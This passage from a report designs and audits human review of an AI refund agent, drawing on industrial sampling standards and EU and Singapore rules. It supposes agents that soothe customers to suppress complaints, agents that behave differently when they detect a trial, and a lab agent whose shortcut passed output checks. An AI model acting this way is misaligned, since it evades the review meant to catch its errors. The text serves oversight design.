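Both limits also assume that inspectors catch every defect. At the refund reviewers' catch rate of 80%, if 10% of items were defective, about 2% of items would still go out defective even with nearly every item inspected, which is above the 1.1% limit.

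### The switching rules of ISO 2859-1

For goods that come in batches, called lots, the international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), now in its third edition. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, traces it back to an American military standard. It also covers records and administrative procedures, so refund decisions would not be out of place. Inspectors check a random sample from each lot and accept the lot if the sample contains few enough faults. The results determine how strict the next inspection is. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the thresholds:

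| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | 2 lots fail out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | 5 lots in a row pass |
| Tightened | No more sampling inspection | 5 lots fail during tightened inspection |
| Normal | Reduced | The "switching score", a running record of good results, reaches 30 |
| Reduced | Normal | 1 lot fails |

The main changes ISO lists for the 2026 edition do not alter these thresholds, but they add a further step, skip-lot inspection. Under ISO's 2025 final draft, a producer with good quality controls can qualify after ten suitable lots in a row. Inspectors then check only two lots in five, chosen at random.

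Under the standard, tightening is automatic, to protect the customer, while loosening is an incentive that the "responsible authority" may grant or withhold.

For the refund agent, the rule would tighten review after two failures within five days. Suppose each day's cases are a lot, reviewers check 200 of them, and a day fails if they find five or more serious errors. (The cutoff is invented and doesn't come from ISO's tables.) With a 1% error rate, the rule would tighten review about once every 500 days. If the error rate doubled, it would take about 12 days. A CUSUM of the same findings is slightly quicker and gives fewer false alarms, but anyone can follow the two-in-five rule with a calendar. According to ASQ, a professional society for quality control, Dodge advised, "If you want a method or system used, keep it simple!"

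In all these plans, the amount of inspection depends on what inspectors find, not on how customers react. Inspectors choose the sample, the findings arrive at once, and a producer cannot improve them by being pleasant to customers. Industrial practice is therefore a good precedent for reducing review when reviewers find few errors, but not for reducing it when complaints fall.

### Review as a sensor

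Sampling may not look worth doing at all when costs alone decide. Hryniewicz describes a result for processes with a constant defect rate and costs that rise in proportion to the number of items. The cheapest policy is then to inspect either everything or nothing, depending on which side of a break-even point the defect rate lies:

break-even rate = cost of an inspection / (cost of a defect that gets through − cost of correcting one).

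Suppose a review costs the refund shop $4, an error that reaches a customer costs $410, and correcting a caught error costs $10. Catching an error then saves $400. Reviewers catch 80% of errors, so review breaks even at an error rate of 4 / (0.8 × 400), or 1.25%. Reviewing nothing is cheapest when the agent's error rate is 1%, and reviewing everything is cheapest when it is 2%. If the rate is constant and known, reviewing 20% of cases is never the cheapest choice. Partial review makes sense because the rate can change, and the shop needs some reviews to detect when it crosses the break-even point.

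The speed of the warning depends on how many cases people read. For a CUSUM of reviewers' findings, designed to detect a doubling and with the usual threshold of 6.9,

detection delay ≈ 6.9 / (0.386 × errors found per day),

where 0.386 is 2 ln 2 − 1. At 200 reviews a day, reviewers normally find 1.6 errors, which gives the 11 days mentioned earlier. The table shows how the delay grows as review falls.

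| Review rate | Reviews a day | Delay in detecting a doubling | Extra errors reaching customers before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 11 days | 95 |
| 10% | 100 | 22 days | 205 |
| 5% | 50 | 45 days | 430 |
| 1% | 10 | 224 days | 2,200 |

The formula somewhat overstates the longer delays, since a lower threshold would do when errors are so rare, but less review still means slower detection. Cutting review from 20% to 5% lets through only 1.2 more errors a day while the agent is stable. If the agent then gets worse, the shop learns of it a month later than it would have at 20%, so the cut also delays the evidence that reducing review was a mistake.

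Lowering the review rate also makes the shop more dependent on complaints, which take about 37 days to reveal a doubling. Below a review rate of about 6%, complaints would give an earlier warning than review, even though the agent can influence them.

### A draft rule for the refund agent

The shop could write its rule along these lines. The numbers are one reasonable choice among several.

| Part of the rule | Refund agent |
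|---|---|
| Review floor | 10% of cases, drawn at random |
| Higher levels | 20% and 40% |
| Reduction | One level, at most every 40 days, if 2,000 random reviews find 22 serious errors or fewer and no user metric is in alarm |
| No change | 23 to 29 errors |
| Increase | To 40% the next day, after 30 or more errors or any alarm |
| Actions that nobody can undo | 100%, always |
| Authorisation | A named person signs every reduction; increases need no signature |
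| New version of the agent | Must earn its own reductions |

An agent with a 1% error rate qualifies for reduced review about 94% of the time, and one with a 2% error rate about 4% of the time. These figures assume that the catch rate stays at 80%. If it fell to 40%, the agent with the 2% error rate would qualify about 94% of the time, so the shop should also require a recent test with seeded errors before any reduction.

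### The review floor

The *review floor* is the lowest review rate the rule allows, however good the signals are. In Dodge's plan the floor is the fraction f, and in skip-lot inspection it is two lots in five.

The floor works like insurance against an undetected rise in errors. With the costs above and a 1% error rate, 100 daily reviews cost the shop $80 a day more than they save, but an undetected doubling of errors would cost it about $3,800 a day. The drawback is that most reviews of a good agent find no errors. If the refund agent's error rate fell to 0.1%, 100 reviews a day would find one error about every 12 days. Reviewers who almost never see an error may also become less alert, though seeded errors can help with that.

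A shop can write the floor as a number of daily reviews if it wants to limit the delay before an alarm, or as a percentage if it wants to limit how many extra errors reach customers first. A fixed number limits the delay because the CUSUM needs about 2,200 reviewed cases to detect a doubling of the error rate from 1%, whatever the volume. With a 10% floor, about 205 extra errors reach customers before the alarm whether the agent handles 1,000 cases a day or 10,000, because the busier shop gets its alarm ten times sooner. The shop with 50 cases a day would need 45 days to detect a doubling even if it reviewed everything, so a low floor is hard to justify there.

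### Letting user metrics raise review but not lower it

Complaints can fall because the agent has improved, because reviewers caught more of its errors, because confirmations are late, or because the agent has learned to soothe people. A rule that cuts review in all four cases will often be wrong. Complaints can also rise for harmless reasons, such as a new button on the website, but raising review then only wastes some reviewers' time. That does less harm than wrongly cutting review, which is the main reason to let user metrics raise review but not lower it.

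The soothing agent from earlier shows the benefit. Its errors increase without raising complaints, so no complaint alarm goes off, but the rule doesn't cut review either, and reviewers' findings still reveal the increase.

The rule ignores some real evidence. Customers notice things that reviewers miss, such as money that never arrives, so a long period without such problems is a good sign about the agent. The shop can recover some of this evidence by contacting customers at random, as described in the previous section, and checking what they say against the records. This is an audit because the shop chose whom to ask, so the results can reasonably count towards reducing review, but the number of people who chose to complain shouldn't.

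A one-way rule also gives the team that runs the agent a reason to keep complaints down, since complaints can only increase review. Someone outside that team should control the complaint form.

### Slow reductions and fast increases

Dodge's successors soon added more levels. Lieberman and Solomon published a plan in 1955 in which each run of i good items moves inspection to a lower rate, and a defect moves it back one level. Derman, Littauer and Solomon proposed versions in 1957 that tighten faster, including one in which any defect during sampling brings back full inspection. If i is 100, each level halves the inspection rate, and there is no lowest level, the formulas in Hryniewicz's review show that at most 1.1% of outgoing items are defective when a defect moves inspection back one level, and at most 0.7% when it brings back full inspection.

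For the refund agent, the 40 days between reductions give complaints about the first affected cases time to arrive. The shop can increase review without waiting for them, but the increase will stop only some of the errors. If the agent's error rate is 2%, going from 10% to 40% review reduces the errors that reach customers from 18.4 a day to 13.6. The extra reviews are more useful for finding out whether the alarm is real, because the shop can review 2,000 cases in five days instead of 20 days. Meanwhile, somebody should look for the cause and return to the previous version of the agent if there is one, because that could remove the extra errors altogether.

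If the shop doesn't have enough reviewers for 400 cases a day, it can give the agent fewer cases until the alarm is resolved. That is better than asking the same people to read four times as fast.

### A gap between the thresholds

Under Dodge's plan with i = 100 and f = 0.1, the refund agent would return to full review roughly once a day, even with a steady 1% error rate. Reviewers would not know how many cases to expect the next morning. Hryniewicz considers switching after a single defect the plan's weakest point. Dodge and Torrey's 1951 version, CSP-2, brings back full inspection only if a second defect appears within a set number of inspected items after the first. If that number is 100, sampling lasts about 2,600 items at a time instead of 1,000. However, CSP-2 responds more slowly to a real drop in quality.

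A single threshold causes the same problem in the refund shop. Suppose the rule reduced review after 22 errors or fewer in 2,000 reviews and increased it after 23 or more. For an agent with a steady error rate of 1.4%, it would reduce review about half the time and increase it the other half, purely by chance. With the gap in the draft rule, it would increase review only 7% of the time and leave it unchanged 41% of the time. AWS's scheme, described earlier, uses a five-point gap between scores for the same purpose.

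An agent inside the gap keeps whatever review rate it already has. If its error rate crept up from 1% to 1.4% while it was at the floor, it might stay there for a long time, with 40% more errors reaching customers. The shop should therefore make the gap only as wide as the noise in its counts requires. In 2002, Bourke suggested another remedy, using CUSUMs to make both switches so that each draws on more than the latest defect. In his examples, this method returned to full inspection much less often than CSP-1 or CSP-2 with the same limit on outgoing defects.

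### Separate rates for severe and irreversible errors

An overall error rate treats a refund that is $5 short the same as $5,000 sent to the wrong bank account. ISO's standard avoids this by letting inspectors sort faults into classes, with a much lower tolerable rate for the most serious class.

For the worst errors, though, the shop cannot use results to set the review rate. If reviewers find none in 2,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.19%, or almost two a day. Waiting for enough evidence would mean letting the harm happen first. The shop should base its review of these actions on what an error would do and whether anyone could reverse it. If ten cases a day involve large payments to new accounts, checking all of them means reviewing only 1% of the volume.

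Giving every type of case its own review rate, much as the Digital Apprentice does for skills, would leave less evidence about each type. If the shop split 200 daily reviews equally among four types of case, each with a 1% error rate, it would need 45 days instead of 11 to detect that the error rate had doubled in one of them. Two or three categories, based on how bad an error would be, are probably enough for an agent of this size.

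### Who authorises a reduction

Weber and Taneja's scheme, like ISO's, requires human approval to loosen control but not to tighten it. A person can know things that aren't in the figures, such as that the complaint form was broken for two weeks or that the returns policy changes on Monday. Requiring approval also makes someone answerable for the decision.

But the signature may become a formality. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a manager who is short of reviewers has a strong reason to approve every reduction the rule suggests. The draft rule makes this less likely by spacing reductions 40 days apart, so nobody has to consider more than nine a year and each can get proper attention. It also lets the shop choose a signer who doesn't pay for the reviewers. Under ISO's draft, the responsible authority can be the producer, the customer or an independent body. At the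 shop, the signer might be the head of customer complaints, who should see the audit results and seeded tests and write down why the reduction is safe.

### Starting again after a model change

ISO's standard applies separately to each production process, and a new model is in effect a new process. The 2,000 cases reviewed under the old model are poor evidence about the new one. Even a new system prompt can drastically change an agent's accuracy, as it did in Naveed and Fain's experiment.

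A full reset after every change would require a lot of review. A shop that updates its agent six times a year has about 61 days between updates. If each version started at 40% review and waited 40 days for its first reduction, none would reach the 10% floor, and the shop would review about a third of its cases over the year. Staff might then put off useful updates, including ones that fix errors.

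Trying the new version on a small share of cases lets fewer serious errors reach customers. The shop sends the new version 200 randomly chosen cases a day, reviews all of them, and keeps the old version for the rest. After ten days, it has its 2,000 reviews. If the new version's error rate is 2%, about 8 serious errors reach customers during the trial, compared with 136 if it had taken over every case at 40% review. The agent shouldn't be able to tell that it is on trial, or it could behave like White's demon.

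If the version passes, review can start at 20% and fall further on the usual terms. The shop could shorten the trial for small edits, such as a corrected spelling, but someone other than the person who made the edit should decide what counts as small.

### Does a one-way rule ratchet upward?

If user metrics can only raise review, false alarms will eventually raise it to the maximum. Suppose a shop tests five independent metrics every month at the 5% significance level, adds ten percentage points of review after any month with an alarm, and never lowers it. The chance of at least one false alarm is 23% a month. Review would go from 20% to 100% in about three years with no change in the agent, and by then the reviewers would be too tired to catch much.

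Some industrial inspection plans had rules that could make full inspection permanent. In one that Belyaev published in 1975, every defect found during full inspection lengthens the run of good items needed to leave it. Hryniewicz notes that if i × p is at least 1, inspection ends up at 100% permanently. With i = 100, any agent with an error rate of 1% or more would end up under full review permanently.

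The draft rule avoids the ratchet by letting the results of random review bring the rate down. But if the shop always waited 40 days before each reduction, returning from 40% to 10% after a false alarm at the floor would take 80 days and 16,000 extra reviews. That wait makes sense when the rule relies on complaints, which arrive late and change with the amount of review. Reviewers' findings have neither problem, so after an alarm the shop could make an exception and return directly to the earlier rate once 2,000 random reviews find 22 errors or fewer. This takes five days and about 1,500 extra reviews.

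Audits can clear an alarm only if reviewers can recognise the error. Suppose complaints jump because the agent approves refunds correctly but a fault in the payment system loses the money. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with the agent's decisions. Before anyone restores the earlier review rate, a person should read the complaints and check whether a reviewer could have seen the problem. If not, more review of the same kind won't help, and the shop needs to change what reviewers check or fix the fault.

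The rule also needs a limit on how long heavy review can last. The American military standard MIL-STD-1235C caps the number of items checked during full inspection. When that cap is reached, inspection stops until somebody has corrected the process. ISO's limit of five failed lots under tightened inspection has the same effect. If the refund agent is still at 40% after 60 days and hasn't passed the test, the shop should repair it, replace it or take it out of service.

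## Three review policies compared, and how to audit one in use

The draft rule lets the shop review as few as 10% of cases, so its alarms come later than they would with a larger audit. To see what the shop gains and loses, compare three policies for the refund agent:

- Policy A reviews a random 20% of cases whatever happens. Only reviewers' findings can raise an alarm.
- Policy B lets complaints alone set the review rate. After a quiet period the rate has fallen to 5%, and nobody counts the errors that reviewers find.
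- Policy C reviews a random 10% of cases, the draft rule's floor. Complaints can raise review but never lower it.

All three policies use a CUSUM set to detect a doubling of errors, with the usual threshold of 6.9 for an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms. When errors double, the alarm takes 6.9 / (0.386 × N) days, where N is the normal daily number of errors found or complaints confirmed. If the alarm relies on complaints, it also takes as long as the complaints lag behind the errors.

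- Under A, reviewers normally find 1.6 errors a day, so the alarm comes after 11.2 days. Meanwhile 16.8 errors a day reach customers, or 188 in all.
- Under B, the shop normally confirms 2.88 complaints a day, so the detector needs 6.2 days of cases. With the 30-day lag, the alarm comes after 36.2 days. At 19.2 errors a day, that makes 695.
- Under C, reviewers normally find 0.8 errors a day, so the alarm comes after 22.3 days. At 18.4 errors a day, that makes 411. Complaints would take about 37 days, so the audit gives the first warning.

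| Case | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Errors double openly | About 190 reach customers in 11 days | About 695 in 36 days | About 410 in 22 days |
| 2. Errors double and complaints are suppressed | About 190 in 11 days | No alarm; about 1,730 in 90 days | About 410 in 22 days |
| 3. Nothing changes: cases read a day | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| 3. Nothing changes: errors reaching customers a day | 8.4 | 9.6 | 9.2 |

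In case 2, the agent's soothing messages keep the number of complaints level, as in the earlier example. For a fair comparison, suppose somebody restores the agent's old version on the day of the alarm. Over the same 90 days, about 850 errors would then reach customers under A and 1,030 under C, compared with 1,730 under B.

The table slightly overstates C's performance, because C runs two detectors and so has more false alarms. Raising both thresholds to 7.6 would correct this and delay C's alarm by about two days. The table also overstates B's performance, because a rule that relies on month-old complaints might keep cutting review after the agent gets worse.

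### What could change the ranking

The delay formula overstates delays when events are rare, so the next table uses thresholds tuned to an actual average of 1,000 days between false alarms. The table covers only visible trouble, as in case 1, and shows the time until the alarm and the number of errors that reach customers before it.

| What changes | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
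| Nothing except the thresholds | 9 days, 150 errors | 36 days, 690 | 15 days, 275 |
| Catch rate of 15% instead of 80% | 31 days, 600 | 36 days, 710 | 36 days, 710 |
| Lag of 2 days instead of 30 | 9 days, 150 | 8 days, 150 | 8 days, 150 |
| 50 cases a day instead of 1,000 | 78 days, 65 | 82 days, 79 | 84 days, 77 |
| Harm that reviewers cannot see | No alarm; 1,660 in 90 days | 35 days, 690 | 35 days, 680 |

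If A's reviewers had a catch rate of 15%, close to that of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, A would lose most of its lead. Below about 12%, complaints would give an earlier warning than the reviewers. Tuning matters here because, with a threshold of 6.9, Policy A would need 60 days to raise an alarm and do worse than B. If the agent also suppressed complaints, A would still raise an alarm after 31 days and C after 51, but B would raise none.

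Shortening the lag helps B most. If the shop could confirm complaints in two days, all three policies would perform about equally well in case 1, and B would need the least reading. Faster complaint handling would also help the shop under C.

At 50 cases a day, where the lag matters less, the policies again perform similarly, and none performs well. Reviewing all 50 cases would take no more reading than B's 5% does at the larger shop. It would detect the doubling in about 25 days, and only about 5 errors would reach customers in that time.

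The last row shows most clearly why a review policy should use customer complaints. If the payment fault from the previous section loses the money in 10 cases a day, Policy A never raises an alarm. If 30% of the affected customers complain, Policies B and C both detect the fault about five days after the first complaints mature.

### When complaints alone do well

Policy B works well when customers can see a failure, nearly always report it and get a quick answer, and when the agent cannot influence whether they complain. An agent that books delivery slots might come close to meeting these conditions. A customer whose parcel doesn't arrive notices the same day, and the courier's records can confirm it. For refunds, the shop would first have to shorten the lag and stop letting the agent handle the refusal messages.

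B's low review rate also matters less than its failure to use what reviewers find. Fifty random reviews a day normally turn up 0.4 errors. With a tuned threshold, a CUSUM of those findings would detect a doubling of the error rate in about 25 days, instead of the 45 that the formula gives. This is sooner than complaints would reveal it, and the method works even if the agent suppresses complaints. The shop already pays for these reviews, so it only has to pick the cases at random and count the errors.

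Costs depend on how often the agent gets worse. At the prices in the previous section, B saves $40 a day compared with C while nothing changes. But in one open doubling, B lets through about 220 more errors over the same 36 days, which cancels nearly six years of savings. Policy A costs $80 a day more than C and saves about $25,000 in each doubling, so A is cheaper than C if errors double more often than about once every ten months. Errors could easily double that often in a shop that changes its agent six times a year and skips the trials. These sums assume that somebody fixes the agent as soon as the alarm goes off.

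### What to ask for in an audit

An auditor rarely knows an agent's true error rate in advance, so the first job is to find out whether the records could reveal it. The auditor should ask for:

- the written rule, including past versions and the dates they changed;
- a log of every change in the review rate, with the evidence for it and the name of whoever approved it;
- each case's probability of review, the agent's proposed decision and the final decision;
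- the results of tests with seeded errors, for each review rate in use;
- complaints, with the dates of the decision, the complaint and its confirmation;
- the agent's version history, and any study that compared the metric with careful judgements of cases.

Official and supplier guidance already recommends some of these records. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends recording the action the system proposed and the one the responsible person finally took. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises logging each oversight decision with the time, the reviewer's identity and the reviewer's reasons. Neither list includes the probability of review.

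If an outside supplier runs the agent, the organisation may not hold the logs. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, recommend adopting an agent only if the supplier agrees to provide access to incident logs, allow independent assessment and retain data. If the organisation waited until after an accident to negotiate these terms, it would depend on the supplier's goodwill.

### The questions, in order

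1. **What can lower the review rate?** The auditor should trace the last few reductions back to the data behind them. If complaints, ratings or repeat use counted in favour of a reduction, the scheme resembles Policy B, whatever its written rule says.

2. **Did chance pick the reviewed cases?** If each of 30,000 monthly cases had a 10% probability of review, the log should show about 3,000 reviews, give or take 100. A total of 2,700 would mean that somebody skipped cases. The auditor should repeat the count for each type of case, since reviewers may avoid the slow ones.

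3. **How many errors do reviewers catch?** AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes to test the people overseeing a system, but only in test environments, because a deliberate mistake in live use could cause a real one. That is safer, but people may be more alert in a test than on an ordinary afternoon. Seeding errors into ordinary work, with the safeguards described earlier, gives a more realistic catch rate.

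4. **What is the agent's own error rate?** The auditor can now calculate it from the findings, the probabilities and the catch rate, then compare it with the figure that the scheme used. A second expert should recheck a random sample of the cases that reviewers approved.

5. **Do complaints and findings agree?** At a steady 10% review rate, the refund shop should confirm about 248 complaints per 90 days of cases, and reviewers should find about 72 errors. If a better agent had cut complaints by a third, findings should also have fallen, to about 48.

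6. **Had the outcomes arrived before each cut?** For every reduction that relied on complaints, the auditor should look up the newest decisions whose complaints were complete at the time. If those decisions came from before the previous reduction, the shop cut review again without seeing the effects of its last cut.

7. **How soon would the scheme detect a doubling today?** The auditor can replay old data, adding to each day's findings those of another randomly chosen day. This roughly doubles the error rate while keeping the usual noise. Repeating the exercise from many starting dates gives an average delay, which the organisation can compare with the delay it expected.

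8. **What happened after real alarms?** The records should show who raised review, how quickly, and what they found. Passi and Singh also recommend specifying in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its credentials or require it to redo its work. If nobody on duty had that authority, a fast detector would have prevented little harm.

The auditor should also examine how the agent reached a sample of correct decisions. Passi and Singh describe a laboratory that asked an AI agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and a check of the output alone would have passed it. A refund agent that approves every claim under $20 could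 look equally accurate until the shop's customers or policies change.

### Applying the questions to Dayos

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a real scheme that these questions apply to. Dayos, a business-automation company, uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. The company assigned each type of request to a tier based on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether people could realistically review each step.

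The lowest tier covers 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests. The agent proposes a solution, the user confirms or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket closes. No engineer checks the action first, but a reviewer audits a cross-section of these requests every two weeks. For another 30% of requests, an engineer must approve what the agent proposes. The agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10%.

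The tiers depend on possible harm instead of satisfaction, which is sensible. The users' confirmations are weaker evidence, because someone who receives more access than she should have has little reason to object, and the ticket would close normally. The biweekly audit is therefore the main protection against that error, which makes the second question important. In its account, IMDA doesn't explain how the reviewer picks the cross-section, how many tickets it contains, or how many errors would move a type of request back to human approval.

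### Signs of failure

| What the records show | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| User metrics improve while audit findings stay flat | The agent's messages or the complaint process changed, but its error rate didn't |
| Cuts come closer together than outcomes can mature | The rule is reacting to cases from before its last change |
| Nobody recorded the probabilities of review | Nobody can work out the agent's error rate from the findings |
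| Reviewers reject less and decide faster | They may be approving cases without reading them |
| Accuracy falls at every check but stays above the minimum | The agent is getting steadily worse |
| Managers raise an alarm threshold just after an alarm | They are adjusting the rule to avoid extra review |

None of these proves that customers suffered harm. Unlike the rest, though, missing probabilities undermine the evidence for every past reduction, so the shop should return to a fixed random audit until it has new data.

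On the fourth sign, IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and warns that a low rate may mean the reviewers are rubber-stamping. Weber and Taneja's design counts a low rate towards promotion, so the auditor should check it against the seeded tests. IMDA also suggests looking at response times and at reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'.

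An example from AESIA's guide to monitoring shows why the trend matters. A system that evaluates staff for promotion scores 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2% in successive accuracy tests that require at least 98%. It passes every time, but its error rate has doubled twice, from 0.2% to 0.8%. An auditor who saw only the passes would miss the increase, so AESIA recommends keeping a history of the results.

### What the EU AI Act requires

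The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone high-risk category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Articles 14 and 72 would therefore probably apply to an agent that decides on loans, but not to the shop's ordinary refund agent.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight, which must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 14 sets no general review rate. Its closest rule requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for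 some law-enforcement and border uses.

Article 72 covers monitoring after a system goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 72* page says the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. This lets the provider check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. Organisations that use the system may supply some of the data, and AESIA's guide says they must report abnormal behaviour to the provider.

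These duties start later than the dates in many older summaries. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

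Article 72 appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because it is in Chapter IX and falls outside the postponement. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Article 14 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 72 can have little practical effect until there are high-risk requirements to monitor. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

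### Singapore's guidance, and whether good results justify less review

Singapore's framework is guidance for organisations, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. The current version, published in May 2026 and updated in June, acknowledges that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It recommends that humans approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, that organisations regularly audit whether this approval works, and that they monitor agents continuously, with logs that nobody can delete.

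The two EU articles and Singapore's framework contain no rule that lets an organisation reduce review because of good outcome data, but they don't forbid it outright. An organisation could argue under Article 14 that its results show a lower risk, so less review is "commensurate". The argument would be stronger if the results came from random audits rather than complaints, but a good record would not make the remaining errors any less severe.

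For high-risk uses, AESIA's non-binding guide usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when the volume is high. It does not particularly recommend relying on later checks, because the harm may be hard to reverse. An organisation that followed this advice would normally keep reviewing 100% of a high-risk system's actions, regardless of its results. AESIA plans to update the guide, which dates from December 2025, before the EU amended the Act.

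Singapore's framework comes closer to accepting reductions in human review. It gives the example of Stability Solutions, a blockchain company whose staff vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. The company expects this control to become unnecessary as the agent becomes safer and more reliable, but the example gives no test for deciding when. Elsewhere, IMDA classes "autonomy adjustments" as material changes that may require a full governance review. A company following this advice could use outcome data as evidence in the review, but it would not let a good month of ratings automatically reduce human checking.
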